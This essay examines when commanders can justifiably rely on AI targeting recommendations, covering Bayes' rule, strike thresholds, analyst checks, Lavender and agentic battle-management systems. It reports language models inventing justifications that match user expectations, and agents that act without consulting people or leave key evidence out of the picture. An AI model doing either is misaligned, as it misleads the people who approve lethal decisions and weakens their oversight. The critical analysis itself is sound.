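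A commander may rely on the output only if doing so is better than the available alternatives. Suppose a second drone with a better camera is ten minutes away and the launcher has a broken axle. Waiting then carries little risk, and the evidence will improve. Wood thinks the useful comparison is between people working with a system and people working without it, and if they could otherwise only guess, a model that is right 80 percent of the time may be the best thing they have. But being better than a guess doesn't make a model good enough to justify killing. Holding fire is also an alternative, though *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) warns that restraint can be ethically problematic too, when leaders accept avoidable harm to keep their own hands clean. In the riverbed case, that harm falls on the town.

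Finally, the evidence has to be strong enough for the stakes. Suppose the other large vehicles in the riverbed are buses taking people out of the town, instead of abandoned lorries. The chance of a mistake is still one in twenty, but a mistake would now kill forty people. Schmidt and Blatt argue that the standard for calling a process reliable rises with the moral stakes, and they borrow a well-known example. Someone sees a long queue at the bank on a Friday and drives home because they remember that it opens on Saturdays. Their memory seems enough if a late deposit means a small fine, but they ought to check the opening hours if it means disaster. Philosophers dispute whether the stakes change what a person knows or only what they should do about it. A commander doesn't have to settle that dispute, because on either view they must be more certain before a strike near buses than before one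 near abandoned lorries.

These conditions come in degrees, and they affect one another. A light frost changes the scene less than a foot of snow does, and a change in the surroundings usually makes the system's calibration worse too. A commander can sometimes compensate for doubt about one condition by other means, such as timing the strike for when no bus is on the road.

### What a commander has to take from others

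The commander in the riverbed case could personally confirm perhaps two of the seven conditions, namely whether they knew anything that counted against the output and what else they could do. They depended on testers, engineers, analysts and the people who maintain the data feeds to confirm the rest.

Lewis, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, argues that people must be able to administer, understand and assess any use of AI in war, because international law essentially presupposes humans as its agents. Lewis and a co-author later developed the idea of "responsible reliance". They argue that states should maintain a framework that lets everyone involved in using an AI tool rely responsibly on at least the technical aspects of the tool, the conduct of the other people who develop and use it, and the state's policies and processes. They aim to widen a policy debate that has concentrated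 on a single user at a screen.

Suppose the launcher model is good and everyone who handles it is honest and careful. If the supplier updates the model and no policy requires new trials, the commander's trial report describes a model that is no longer in use. Examining only the commander and the screen would not reveal this problem. Reliance on other people can also fail without the commander noticing. Testers may have left cloudy days out of their report because the contract specified clear weather, and the commander could not tell this from the summary.

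This seems right as an account of what states owe their commanders, but it gives no figure for how accurate a tool must be before anyone may rely on it for a strike. A commander may also have to decide before the state has built the framework.

Schmidt and Blatt propose independent certification, which could partly justify reliance. Certifiers would assess a system against recognised standards, and its developers would have to give them a "construction model" listing the main design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. The certifiers would also assess the training of users. In the project behind Schmidt and Blatt's rescue robot, a police officer reads a radiation map that works for solid objects but may miss other kinds of contamination. The map could pass every technical test and still mislead an officer who hadn't learnt this. Schmidt and Blatt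 add that trust in certifiers is likely to be reasonable only where critics are free to expose misconduct. Secrecy makes that hard in an army, which is one reason to publish at least some incident reports, as Probasco and colleagues recommend.

Probasco and colleagues propose that commanders qualify operators by examination, recertify whole units as conditions change, and appoint an AI safety officer in each unit. According to *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, commanders and operators need to make conscious decisions about AI systems in each context, informed by the system's function, their training on it, what they know about the target and the environment, and the law of war.

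### How often a flag is right

Even an honest, careful test report can mislead a commander who reads it in the obvious way. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system scans people rather than vehicles, and that in trials it flagged 90 percent of fighters and 5 percent of civilians. The 90 percent is the share of known fighters who were flagged, not the probability that a flagged person is a fighter, which is what the commander needs to know.

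Write P(flag | fighter) for the probability of a flag given that the person is a fighter, which is 0.90 here. There are two ways to calculate the chance that a person picked at random is a fighter with a flag. One is to multiply the share of fighters by the chance that a fighter gets a flag. The other is to multiply the share of people with flags by the chance that such a person is a fighter. Both must give the same answer:

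P(fighter) × P(flag | fighter) = P(flag) × P(fighter | flag)

Dividing both sides by P(flag) gives Bayes' rule:

P(fighter | flag) = P(fighter) × P(flag | fighter) ÷ P(flag)

Some flags fall on fighters and some on civilians, so P(flag) is the sum of the two groups. P(fighter) is the base rate, the share of real targets among everyone the system examines. If it is 2 percent, then

P(fighter | flag) = (0.02 × 0.90) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.018 ÷ 0.067, or about 27 percent.

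If it is 30 percent, the same calculation gives 0.27 ÷ 0.305, or about 89 percent. This may be easier to see with numbers of people, so the table assumes that the system scans 10,000.

| Share of fighters | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 30% | 2,700 | 350 | 89% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

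The software is equally accurate in every row. At a base rate of 2 percent, there are 49 civilians for every fighter, so wrongly flagging 5 percent of the civilians produces more flags than correctly flagging nearly all the fighters. For 95 percent of the flags to be right in that population, the system would have to wrongly flag only about 0.1 percent of the civilians.

The last row shows how a sound trial can mislead. Testers could use a convenient test set with equal numbers of fighters and civilians and truthfully report that 95 percent of the flags were right. If an army then ran the system over a city where one person in fifty is a fighter, nearly three flags in four would be wrong. Confidence scores calibrated on the balanced set would be much too high for the same reason. The base rate is therefore one of the circumstances that must resemble the test, and a commander can change it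 without touching the software by widening the search from a trench line to the town behind it.

The base rate is usually unknown. It depends on who counts as a fighter and on how many fighters are in the district, which is often what the army is trying to find out. The 5 percent is also uncertain. Flagged civilians are unlikely to be a random sample, because a fighter's brother, landlord or taxi driver moves and makes calls much as he does. In a district full of such people, false flags would be more common than in the trial. A check by an analyst can improve the figures, but how much depends on how independent the check is.

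### How sure is sure enough

Whether 89 percent would be enough depends on the stakes. Schmidt and Blatt say the threshold should rise with the stakes but give no formula. Decision theory provides a simple one.

Let p be the probability that the target is what the recommendation claims. Let B be the value of a correct strike and C the harm of a wrongful one, both measured against holding fire. A strike then brings B with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p. On average it does more good than harm if

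pB > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and therefore

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If a wrongful strike is as bad as a correct one is good, p must exceed 50 percent. If it is nine times as bad, p must exceed 90 percent, and if it is nineteen times as bad, 95 percent. A flag that is right 27 percent of the time meets the threshold only if a wrongful strike does less than about 37 percent as much harm as a correct one does good. In the riverbed, C was tiny for the abandoned lorries and huge for the buses, so the same 95 percent was enough in the first case and perhaps not in the second.

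B should be net of any harm the strike would do to bystanders when the target is genuine. If a second drone is on its way, striking now also has to be better than waiting for it, and satisfying the formula doesn't establish that.

Many people would reject the whole calculation because they think lives may not be weighed like this. A good argument for their view is that if B is 99 times C, because the target is a very important commander, the formula allows a strike whenever p is above 1 percent, and so allows killing somebody who is almost certainly a civilian. They hold that a civilian has a claim not to be attacked, which the usefulness of killing someone else does not cancel. B and C also have no common unit, so whoever supplies the numbers largely decides the answer. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey raise the more practical worry that turning judgments about a particular context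 into numerical thresholds can steer commanders towards the machine's choice.

A commander who refuses to calculate still makes the trade, though. One who will strike at 95 percent but not at 90 is acting as if a wrongful strike were between nine and nineteen times as bad as a correct one is good. Someone who would accept no risk of killing a civilian by mistake could hardly order a strike at all. The formula is more defensible as a way of ruling strikes out. A strike that fails it even with generous values for B should not go ahead, but one that passes may still be wrong. Setting a minimum for p that applies whatever the value of B would block the case of the very important commander. The legal standards of certainty do not come from this formula.

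### Forecasts, plans and "fit"

All this arithmetic assumes that an output is right or wrong and that somebody could in principle find out which. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, objects that much military AI output is not like that. If a model labels something a tank, operators can in principle check, and retrain the model if it was wrong. A forecast of what the enemy intends offers no such check at the moment of decision, and a plan may never offer one. A plan that failed may still have been the best available, while one that succeeded may have rested on a spurious correlation. Pfaff borrows a distinction from John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution. Reliability, he thinks, is a standard for puzzles. (He also cites Zerilli's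 claim that reliable systems dull their users' attention.)

For mysteries he proposes to ask how well the whole arrangement of people, software and data fits its environment. He divides this into three:

- Representational fit is about whether the system finds the relevant information and presents it accurately and intelligibly, without excessive cost.
- Inferential fit is about whether people and machines together produce plausible explanations that suit the context and can guide action.
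- Adaptive fit is about whether those explanations support timely decisions, and whether feedback leads to better ones in the next round.

In an example from *Fighting with Data* (2026), the monograph behind the commentary, a model flags a group of armoured vehicles in a valley as odd because they are too spread out for defence and too irregular for attack. The soldiers wonder whether the vehicles are a feint or are protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They look for radio signals and supply traffic that would support either idea, and revise their view as reports come in. No accuracy score would measure the quality of this reasoning, and Pfaff is right to want a way of judging it.

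But the line between puzzles and mysteries is less sharp than Pfaff suggests. A forecast that trucks will leave before dawn can be checked that morning, and a headquarters that recorded its forecasts could find out how often they came true, as weather forecasters do. War, however, usually provides too few comparable cases. Probasco and colleagues point out that weather forecasts draw on vast amounts of data and well-understood physics and are still reliable only about a week ahead, whereas a model of uprisings would have at most hundreds of recorded cases to learn from. Enemies also hide what they are doing. Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect records, since a thousand tosses of a fair coin do not help anyone predict the next one. Pfaff's argument applies better to plans than to forecasts, because nobody sees how a rejected plan would have turned out.

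A system's good fit may not justify a particular strike. Pfaff compares trust in a well-fitted system to trust in one's senses, and notes that predators need only catch enough prey to survive. But a predator that misses wastes some energy, while a strike on the wrong man harms him and his family in a way that later adaptation cannot correct. The force may not get feedback about the mistake either. And because Pfaff judges success largely by whether a force adapts faster than its enemy, a system could do well by that measure while misidentifying civilians, unless someone deliberately counted those cases.

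The main difficulty is that fit belongs to an arrangement over many rounds of decisions. At its most specific, in Pfaff's account, it lets a commander know that a system is good enough for a certain mission, place and time. That could justify using the system to suggest where to look next. But whether the man on the motorcycle is a fighter is still a puzzle, however hard it is to solve. A record of reliability also covers many cases, but if this case resembles them, the record gives the commander a probability to compare with a threshold, which fit does not. Pfaff may agree, since *Fighting with Data* presents the approach as a complement to reliability.

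Many recommendations combine the two kinds of question. Suppose a strike is right only if the man is a bomb-maker and intends to plant a bomb tomorrow. If there is a 90 percent chance that he is a bomb-maker, and a 60 percent chance that a bomb-maker in his position intends to plant one tomorrow, the chance that both are true is 54 percent. A page that shows only the 90 percent figure makes the case for the strike look much stronger than it is. Often nobody has a sound basis for the second number, and then the commander needs other evidence of what the man intends.

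### What tests of language models leave out

Nearly all of the seven conditions are hardest to meet with language models. One model may summarise reports, rank targets and draft the case for a strike. Probasco and colleagues contrast such all-purpose assistants with a tool that only works out what a sniper could see from a given spot. Testers can cover the sniper tool's single task thoroughly, but operators of an all-purpose assistant will tend to end up using it for tasks that nobody has tested.

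Asking a model for its reasons is a poor substitute for testing it. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which language models made up justifications that matched the user's expectations rather than how the models had reached their answers. They also cite research that found such explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. A commander who asks "why this house?" may therefore become more confident in the recommendation without gaining a better reason to trust it. An article in Military Strategy Magazine that draws on experiments at the Army War College expresses doubt that language models in their current role suit planning at the operational and strategic levels.

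The tests that companies run are of limited help. Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht, wrote in August 2026 that developers mostly evaluate their models in controlled, static settings, to compare them with competitors or show what they can do. The tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover the law of war or military decision support. They also reveal little about how people use a model when they are short of time and have a superior waiting, and they don't adequately measure over-reliance or the gradual loss of skill. Shoker and Dorsey want states to test the model together with its data, interface and operators, the command structure and the pace of work. Armed forces may have run such trials and kept them secret, but neither outsiders nor a commander who hasn't seen the results can judge them.

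The Pentagon reported that an AI assistant, together with a layer of civilian data for Maven, cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 percent in an army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey note that nobody has independently verified this, and that faster validation isn't necessarily accurate. Staff could save the same amount of time by not reading the information.

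The developers' public positions in 2026 do not show that their models are fit to recommend whom to attack. Refusing to let a model attack by itself does not imply that it is fit for that task. Villar thinks Anthropic's red line on fully autonomous weapons suggests that human authorisation is the main safeguard, and she disputes that it is. Shoker and Dorsey complain that such red lines draw attention away from the decision-support tools the companies are already helping to build. When Palantir's technology chief said that replacing Claude in Maven had no operational impact, he was describing continuity of service, not an error rate.

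Shoker and Dorsey put the burden of proof on states, before deployment. A useful test would not be hard to design. Testers could give a real targeting staff a few hundred old cases whose answers the testers know, with errors planted in some of the model's recommendations. The staff would work in the middle of the night, at the pace of an actual campaign, with a general asking for results. The testers would then count how many of the flawed recommendations reached the commander marked "validated."

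## What earlier analyst checks add to a commander's grounds

The word "validated" on a commander's page is a claim that somebody has already tested the recommendation. Armed forces make this claim when critics ask how commanders can approve recommendations they cannot verify. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said in Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* that "every step that involves AI has a human checking in at the end." Israel's military has given a similar answer to questions about Gaza.

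In principle, a commander who cannot verify an output can be justified in relying on it because analysts tested it first. But this is what Hardwig calls epistemic dependence, so the commander needs good reasons to believe that the analysts had good reasons. A stamp of approval provides those reasons only if the commander knows what normally happens before it is given.

### What the commander has to know about a check

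In the invented city from the earlier example, a system scans 10,000 people, and 27 percent of those it flags are fighters. The commander receives a page about one flagged man, a taxi driver, and an analyst has initialed it under "validated".

The value of the initials depends on what the analyst checked. She may have confirmed that the phone is the taxi driver's and that he is at the address given without learning anything about whether he is a fighter. Who she is also matters, because an analyst who speaks the dialect may recognise a joke that a colleague reading a translation would mistake for an order. If she only reread the phone records that produced the flag, she has learnt little that the software had not already taken into account. Noah Sylvia, in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, writes that analysts should corroborate an identification with another kind of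 intelligence unless the model's certainty is close to 100 percent, and preferably even then.

The time available limits what analysts can check; they cannot, for example, listen to an hour of calls in two minutes. The commander also needs to know how often the analysts reject the software's recommendations.

Nobody has to ask all these questions about every page. A written procedure could set out what analysts normally check, what they check it against and how long they spend, and a monthly count could give the rejection rate. The commander would then only have to ask what was unusual about the taxi driver's case.

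### The arithmetic of successive checks

The system flagged 180 fighters and 490 civilians. Suppose the analyst passes 95 percent of the fighters and 10 percent of the civilians. She then sends on 171 fighters and 49 civilians. This one fairly good check raises the share of correct recommendations from about 27 percent to about 78 percent, but it also removes nine fighters from the list.

The same result comes faster from odds, the number of right recommendations for each wrong one. If a check passes a share *a* of the genuine targets and a share *b* of the false ones, then

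odds after the check = odds before the check × (a ÷ b)

The odds that a recommendation is right start at 180 ÷ 490, or about 0.37. The analyst's check multiplies those odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.10, or 9.5. That gives about 3.5 right recommendations for each wrong one, so 78 percent are right.

A second analyst who is just as good, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first analyst's, multiplies the odds by 9.5 again, and 97 percent of what he passes is right. If he instead passes 90 percent of the civilians the first analyst wrongly passed, his multiplier is only 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, and the share that is right rises from 78 to 79 percent.

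| Stage | Fighters left | Civilians left | Share that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| One analyst | 171 | 49 | 78% |
| Two independent analysts | 162 | 5 | 97% |
| Two analysts, 90% of mistakes repeated | 162 | 44 | 79% |

A commander sees the same two sets of initials whether the analysts err independently or share their mistakes. Of the recommendations both analysts initial, about one in 34 is wrong if they err independently, and more than one in five if they share their mistakes. Real pairs of analysts probably fall between these. If the second analyst repeats half of the first one's mistakes, 13 percent of the recommendations are wrong.

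The first analyst's check may also depend on the software. Her 10 percent is the rate at which she passes civilians whom the software has wrongly flagged, and those are the civilians who look most like fighters. A trial using people picked at random from the street would greatly understate that rate.

The rejection rate helps expose a weak check. In the example, the first analyst rejects 450 of the 670 flags, or two in three. If a unit rejected only 5 percent, the share of right recommendations could rise from 27 percent to at most 27 ÷ 0.95, or about 28 percent, even if every rejection were correct. In general, if a share *p* of the flags is right and the check rejects a share *r*, the share that is right after the check is at most *p* ÷ (1 − *r*). A low rejection rate is therefore reassuring only if the software was already nearly always right. A high rate proves little by itself, because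 an analyst who decided by coin toss would reject about half the flags and leave the share at about 27 percent.

### Why analysts repeat one another's mistakes

Two analysts can make the same mistake about a man because they share data, even if they never speak to each other. The taxi driver's phone was at three fighters' homes because he drove them there. Anyone who sees only the phone records will probably approve him as a target. Someone who also has the city's register of licensed taxis might not, so a new source of data can add more to a commander's grounds than another analyst checking the same records.

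Seeing the machine's label has a similar effect. Once the screen shows "probable fighter, 90%", an analyst tends to look for evidence that fits it, and people in experiments often follow machine advice that is wrong. The score can also be far too high. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, although its confidence score was 90 percent, according to Military Times. Two analysts who trusted that score would have made the same mistakes.

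Rank especially influences the second analyst. A lieutenant who rejects a file that a major has already signed has to contradict the major. The major may have signed quickly because she knew that someone else would review it.

When people are rushed, they all tend to take the same shortcuts, such as glancing at the map and the score, and each check becomes less reliable. If rushing leads the first analyst to wrongly approve 30 percent of the civilians as targets instead of 10 percent, only 54 percent of her recommendations are right.

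Some of this is easy to fix, though finding more time is harder. A headquarters can give the second analyst the raw clips without the score or the first verdict, have the junior person go first, and let the two confer only after both have written down an answer. It can also plant cases with known answers to measure how often the two make the same mistake.

### An hour for each target

If analysts spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets in a day, the work takes 1,000 hours. That requires 125 people on eight-hour shifts, with about 42 working at any time. A second check of the same length doubles the staff needed.

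American forces reportedly struck about 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a CENTCOM spokesman, told Bloomberg, in an article reprinted by Jewish World Review, that AI did the initial screening of data so that analysts could concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. That is a sensible use of the time saved, if the analysts actually get it. A large command could probably find 125 analysts for this work. A cell of 20 soldiers on 12-hour shifts, like the one that matched the output of the 2003 targeting cell in exercises, has 240 working hours a day, which is about 14 minutes for each target even if the soldiers do nothing else.

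Analysts could instead do the checks before a war. Spread over the preceding hundred days, the same 1,000 hours come to ten hours a day, which two people could manage.

### Lavender

Outsiders know more about the reported checks on Lavender, the Israeli system that rated people in Gaza, than about those on any comparable system, though much of this is disputed. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (April 2024) relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. On their account, as Fortune (2024) summarised it, the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they matched, and people with high scores became potential targets. The list of potential targets held as many as 37,000 names at one point. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, relays that Lavender produced at least that many recommendations in the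 first six weeks of the war.

Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt these lists, according to the passage Longreads (2024) reprinted. It did not require them to examine the raw intelligence, though it knew the system made errors in about 10 percent of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to confirm the person was male. Another, whom Common Dreams identifies as B., said that verification took "just a few seconds", though the officers had done fuller checks at first.

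If all this is accurate, and the 10 percent is the share of names that were wrong, then about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. If it is instead the share of civilians whom the system misclassified, the share of wrong names would be much larger, because civilians far outnumber militants. A check that the target is male can catch only mistakes about women. If one in ten of the wrong names was a woman's, the check would have removed one name in every hundred and raised the share of correct names from 90 percent to about 91. A commander who knew this could still rely on the system's record, but the analyst's approval would have added almost nothing to it.

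The record would then have had to be good enough by itself. Two of the sources said the army allowed them to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant (The Washington Times, 2024, citing the Guardian). When the name was wrong, those deaths brought no military advantage.

A shortage of staff does not obviously excuse the 20-second checks. Spending an hour on each of 37,000 names over six weeks would take about 37 people on duty around the clock. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) repeats one officer's account of doing dozens of these checks a day with "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Sixty checks of 20 seconds take 20 minutes, so the officer had time for longer ones unless other duties filled the rest of the day.

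The sources' own explanation, reported in Fortune, is that the list was very long and most of the people on it were of low importance. Layton adds in a commentary for RUSI that foot soldiers were the easiest to find and came to dominate the lists. But under the threshold formula, a target's low importance is a reason for more care, because a correct strike gains less.

Israel's military rejects the account and denied on the day of publication that it used AI to create kill lists, according to SiliconANGLE's *IDF denies it uses AI software to target individuals in Gaza* (2024). In a reply to the Guardian, quoted in Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless?*, it described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack. Officers must verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the military's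 own directives, according to a statement carried by ANI.

Later accounts also dispute the first one. Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, two Israeli academics, wrote later that April that such tools are used at a very preliminary stage, and that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine the recommendations in a "target room". Mimran says the reviewers sometimes send recommendations back. David Omand, a former head of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, warned in The National (2024) against "jumping to conclusions", because nobody independent had been given access to the system. He thought that if things were going wrong, the cause was bad rules set by people. That explanation would not rule out inadequate checks, since a rule that 20 seconds is enough could be one of those bad rules.

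Elliott, a war-crimes researcher, thinks both accounts may be true: the military may be describing the procedure as designed, and the officers what happened in the first weeks. He notes that the military does not explicitly deny the 20 seconds. The military announced that it hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he generously estimates that ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any one time. He finds it implausible that ten lawyers could review that many targets carefully. His figures leave each lawyer about 17 minutes per target, which is short but 50 times as long as 20 seconds, and some of the targets probably had files from before the war.

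A former American judge advocate named Cox objected in the comments below Elliott's article. He wrote that not every file needs a lawyer, and he distrusted reporting built on unnamed sources. But he had reviewed thousands of files himself, and several times his concerns had averted a strike that would have killed civilians. His experience is some evidence of what a check can add when a specialist does it.

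Cox and Elliott also disagree about how separate the checkers should be. Elliott wants a firewall between the intelligence staff who propose targets and the operations staff who choose the weapons. He worries about Fire Factory, another Israeli tool, because it seems to merge the two jobs. Cox replies that the two groups work better together and that separating them would increase the risk to civilians. Both have a point, because people who work side by side pass on their mistakes along with their knowledge. An army can keep much of the benefit of both arrangements if each group writes down its own verdict before they meet.

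RUSI's Sylvia says outsiders cannot settle which account is right without access to the systems. If the officers' account is right, a commander who approved Lavender's names was relying on a machine with a known error rate of one in ten. If Mimran and Dahan are right, the commander's grounds came from the target room and depend on how much time its members had and what sources they opened. Neither side has said how many of Lavender's names the target room sent back, which would be the most useful number. Sylvia also saw no sign that the military was correcting its models based on the mistakes they made in use. According to +972 Magazine, the military had stopped assessing the damage from strikes on junior militants. If so, it would soon have been unable to tell whether the error rate was still 10 percent.

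### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

American officials have spoken on the record about both AI and human review, but their statements clarify little about one death. On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets at seven facilities in Iraq and Syria, after a drone attack killed three of its service members in Jordan. Moore told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped to narrow down the targets. She said that Maven's AI helps to find potential targets but does not verify them, and that when the system errs, "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off". This offers limited reassurance, because analysts can judge how obvious the errors are only from the ones they notice.

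Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, died in Iraq that night when a strike hit a parked car a few metres from him. The American military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally, and it sent his family a letter of condolence dated 29 January 2025. Most sources, including those who spoke directly to Airwars' researchers, said he belonged to no armed group, but Airwars also found one that listed him among a militia's "martyrs".

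When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described. In The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, one expert said the answer raised "every red flag I can think of". Moore acknowledged AI's part in the night's strikes as a group, but nobody has established its part in this one. Marijan therefore goes further than the evidence allows in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* by calling al-Rawi the first publicly known victim of a strike in which AI-assisted targeting was officially acknowledged.

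The evidence about human review is just as general. Moore's assurance covers every step that involves AI, but nobody has published what any analyst checked before the bomb hit that car. If it was the right car, the analysts who identified it did their job, and either the check for people nearby failed or nobody was there when the analysts looked. A page could accurately be marked "validated" in any of these cases.

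How reliable a flag is after a check also depends on the conditions. Airwars writes that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 percent in desert terrain like western Iraq's, compared with about 60 percent overall. If those were the shares of flags that are right, the analyst from the invented city, whose check multiplies the odds that a flag is right by 9.5, would raise 60 percent to 93 but 30 percent only to 80. A commander who had learnt to trust her work in good conditions would be relying on a much weaker result in the desert, even though she worked the same way.

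Poor records are the more lasting problem. Airwars reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they have not so far examined the technology used to choose targets. If a military cannot tell which strikes used the software, it cannot work out how often analysts caught the software's mistakes, so the next commander has no rejection rate or error rate to rely on.

### Moving judgment earlier

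If late checks are hurried and hard to trace, one answer is to make the important judgments earlier. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a last-minute human override is the least trustworthy way to fix an algorithm's errors in combat, because the operator has little time and the decision is often irreversible.

Santoro gives the example of an operator who knows that intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. When a white van comes into view, the operator judges it by how it moves and whether its behaviour is odd for the area. Santoro argues that designers can build these cues into a model if they are systematic enough to guide a person, and that otherwise the operator is guessing under stress. He answers the objection that every battle is too new for a model by saying that a tired person is unlikely to cope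 with novelty any better. He wants senior people to decide in advance, as a matter of policy, how many missed threats to accept for each civilian killed. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, instead of second-guessing single targets.

Santoro's argument against a veto is strong when the operator has "no more information than the system itself possesses", which is an extreme case of a dependent check. It is much weaker when the operator has new information. For example, an operator may have just heard on the radio that a local baker is delivering bread in a white van, and an override based on that report brings in a new source. Watching for system-wide problems also requires new information, because someone has to find out which past targets were wrong.

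Burak Oktenli makes a similar case from two American operations in RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*. In Operation Midnight Hammer, on 21 June 2025, seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 bunker-busting bombs on the Iranian nuclear sites at Fordow and Natanz in about 25 minutes. Planners, not the lead pilot, had decided beforehand whether to strike Fordow, with which weapon and with how many, and engineers had tested the bomb repeatedly. Oktenli contrasts this with Operation Epic Fury, the campaign that began in February 2026, in which AI tools did in seconds work that had taken hours or days, according to the American commander.

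He concedes that a few fixed sites, watched for years, are an easier problem than a long list of targets, and that armies cannot script most combat. He claims only that, at any tempo, someone should confirm that the data are still valid, and that this step should be open to later inspection. In the strike on the school in Minab, the data were reportedly about nine years old, and he finds no step that required anyone to check them. Allies also have a stake in this, because a commander from one NATO country can use a "red card" to refuse a strike that breaks national rules only if there is time to see the target and the evidence before the bomb falls.

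One successful night is weak evidence that earlier checks help, since a strike's outcome doesn't reliably show how carefully it was planned. It is still plausible that they help, because people who have months can consult more sources than people who have minutes. But early checks go out of date. An army could deal with much of this by adding a short check on the day of the strike. If an analyst spends five minutes comparing the newest image of each site with the file, 1,000 targets take about 83 hours of work, which four analysts on duty around the clock could finish within a day. The short check only has to establish whether anything has changed, so it depends more on a recent image than on long thought.

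### What the human is there for

Whether an early check can replace a late one also depends on the purpose of involving a human. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that calls for "meaningful human control" are too vague to act on, and that policy needs a taxonomy. According to PRIO (2025), the Oslo peace research institute where she works, the taxonomy separates the purposes, types and targets of human engagement. The targets are what a policy is supposed to govern.

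In her later summary, the purposes are safety, assigning responsibility, human dignity and institutional stability. Some people also hold that only humans can really apply the laws of war, because the people who wrote those laws had humans in mind. The types include control over the system, judgment, deliberation, and preserving a commander's intent or values. Someone who wants to assign blame may insist on control, while someone else may accept any outcome that matches the commander's intent.

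The purposes can call for quite different checks on the taxi driver. For safety, only the number of mistakes a check catches matters, so a second program trained on different data might do better than a second tired analyst. Responsibility requires an identifiable person who understood enough to answer for the decision. Someone who cares about dignity may want a human being to have considered this particular man before he dies, even if that makes the result no more accurate. A 20-second look at whether he is male does almost nothing for safety. It puts the analyst's name in the file, but the analyst learns very little that would help them answer for the decision.

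### When an agent builds the picture

All these checks depend on analysts being able to examine the evidence for themselves. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that language-model agents undermine this. Such an agent is a language model connected to tools and a memory. It breaks an instruction into steps, carries them out, reviews the results and repeats until it reaches the goal. Davidovic does not claim to know how far armies have progressed with these agents. Lattice, a battle-management platform from the American company Anduril, merges data from thousands of sensors into one picture, but she finds no public evidence that it is built around a language model. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, however, calls for agents in battle management and decision support, all the way to "kill chain execution".

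In her example, a commander says in plain language that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks which one. The agent detects that three cameras recorded a little blue matching the hostage's clothing, and gives a probable answer with its reasoning. Older systems could not do this, because programmers had to specify in advance what to look for.

Davidovic names four features that make such agents useful and argues that each takes a decision away from people. The first is initiative. An agent may proceed at a lower confidence without consulting anyone because it has a record that tree shade changed a vehicle's colour last time. The second is interpretation. The agent reconciles a drone's count of vehicles with a patrol's mention of a "small convoy", and the language model has to interpret even a rule about when to consult a human. The third is goal orientation. The agent turns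 the commander's instruction into smaller goals and reorders them as things change. The fourth is memory, which can lead the agent to treat differently two situations that look identical to the analyst, who then can't tell whether the agent had better information or made a mistake.

She compares the result to a police officer who tells a prosecutor that a suspect was seen nearby and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent man in good faith. The officer's omission explains the error more than the prosecutor's signature does. In the same way, she argues, a person who approves a target from data that an agent selected is not exercising judgment in any substantive sense. At minimum, she requires that human judgment be part of the explanation of why this target was struck.

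She answers three objections. The first is that humans designed and tested the agent. She replies that its changing goals and memory put the outcome too far from anything they intended. The second is that people could monitor the agent in real time. She thinks the volume of decisions makes this impossible without another AI system, which would also need checking. The third is that a human still makes the final decision, and she answers it with the example of the prosecutor.

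The agent can lead both analysts to make the same mistake. If it leaves the taxi licence out of the file, both will pass the driver, however carefully and separately they work. The second set of initials then adds little to the first, and neither analyst can tell from the file that anything is missing.

But commanders have always worked from information that others selected. The police officer in her example is human, and so were the staff who once decided which intercepts to forward. By her standard of explanation, many commanders in earlier wars also contributed little judgment. The difference is that somebody could ask those staff what they had left out, and blame them for it. Her argument also concerns human judgment, which is not quite the same as justified reliance. A commander might have good grounds to rely on an agent with an excellent test record even if no human judgment explained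 its choices.

The agent's memory makes that defence hard to use. The agent that passed its tests in March has a different store of past cases by June, and it may now accept evidence it would have judged too weak in March. The test report therefore goes out of date even if nobody updates the model. Freezing the memory, or repeating the tests as it grows, would restore some of the commander's grounds but make the agent less attractive.

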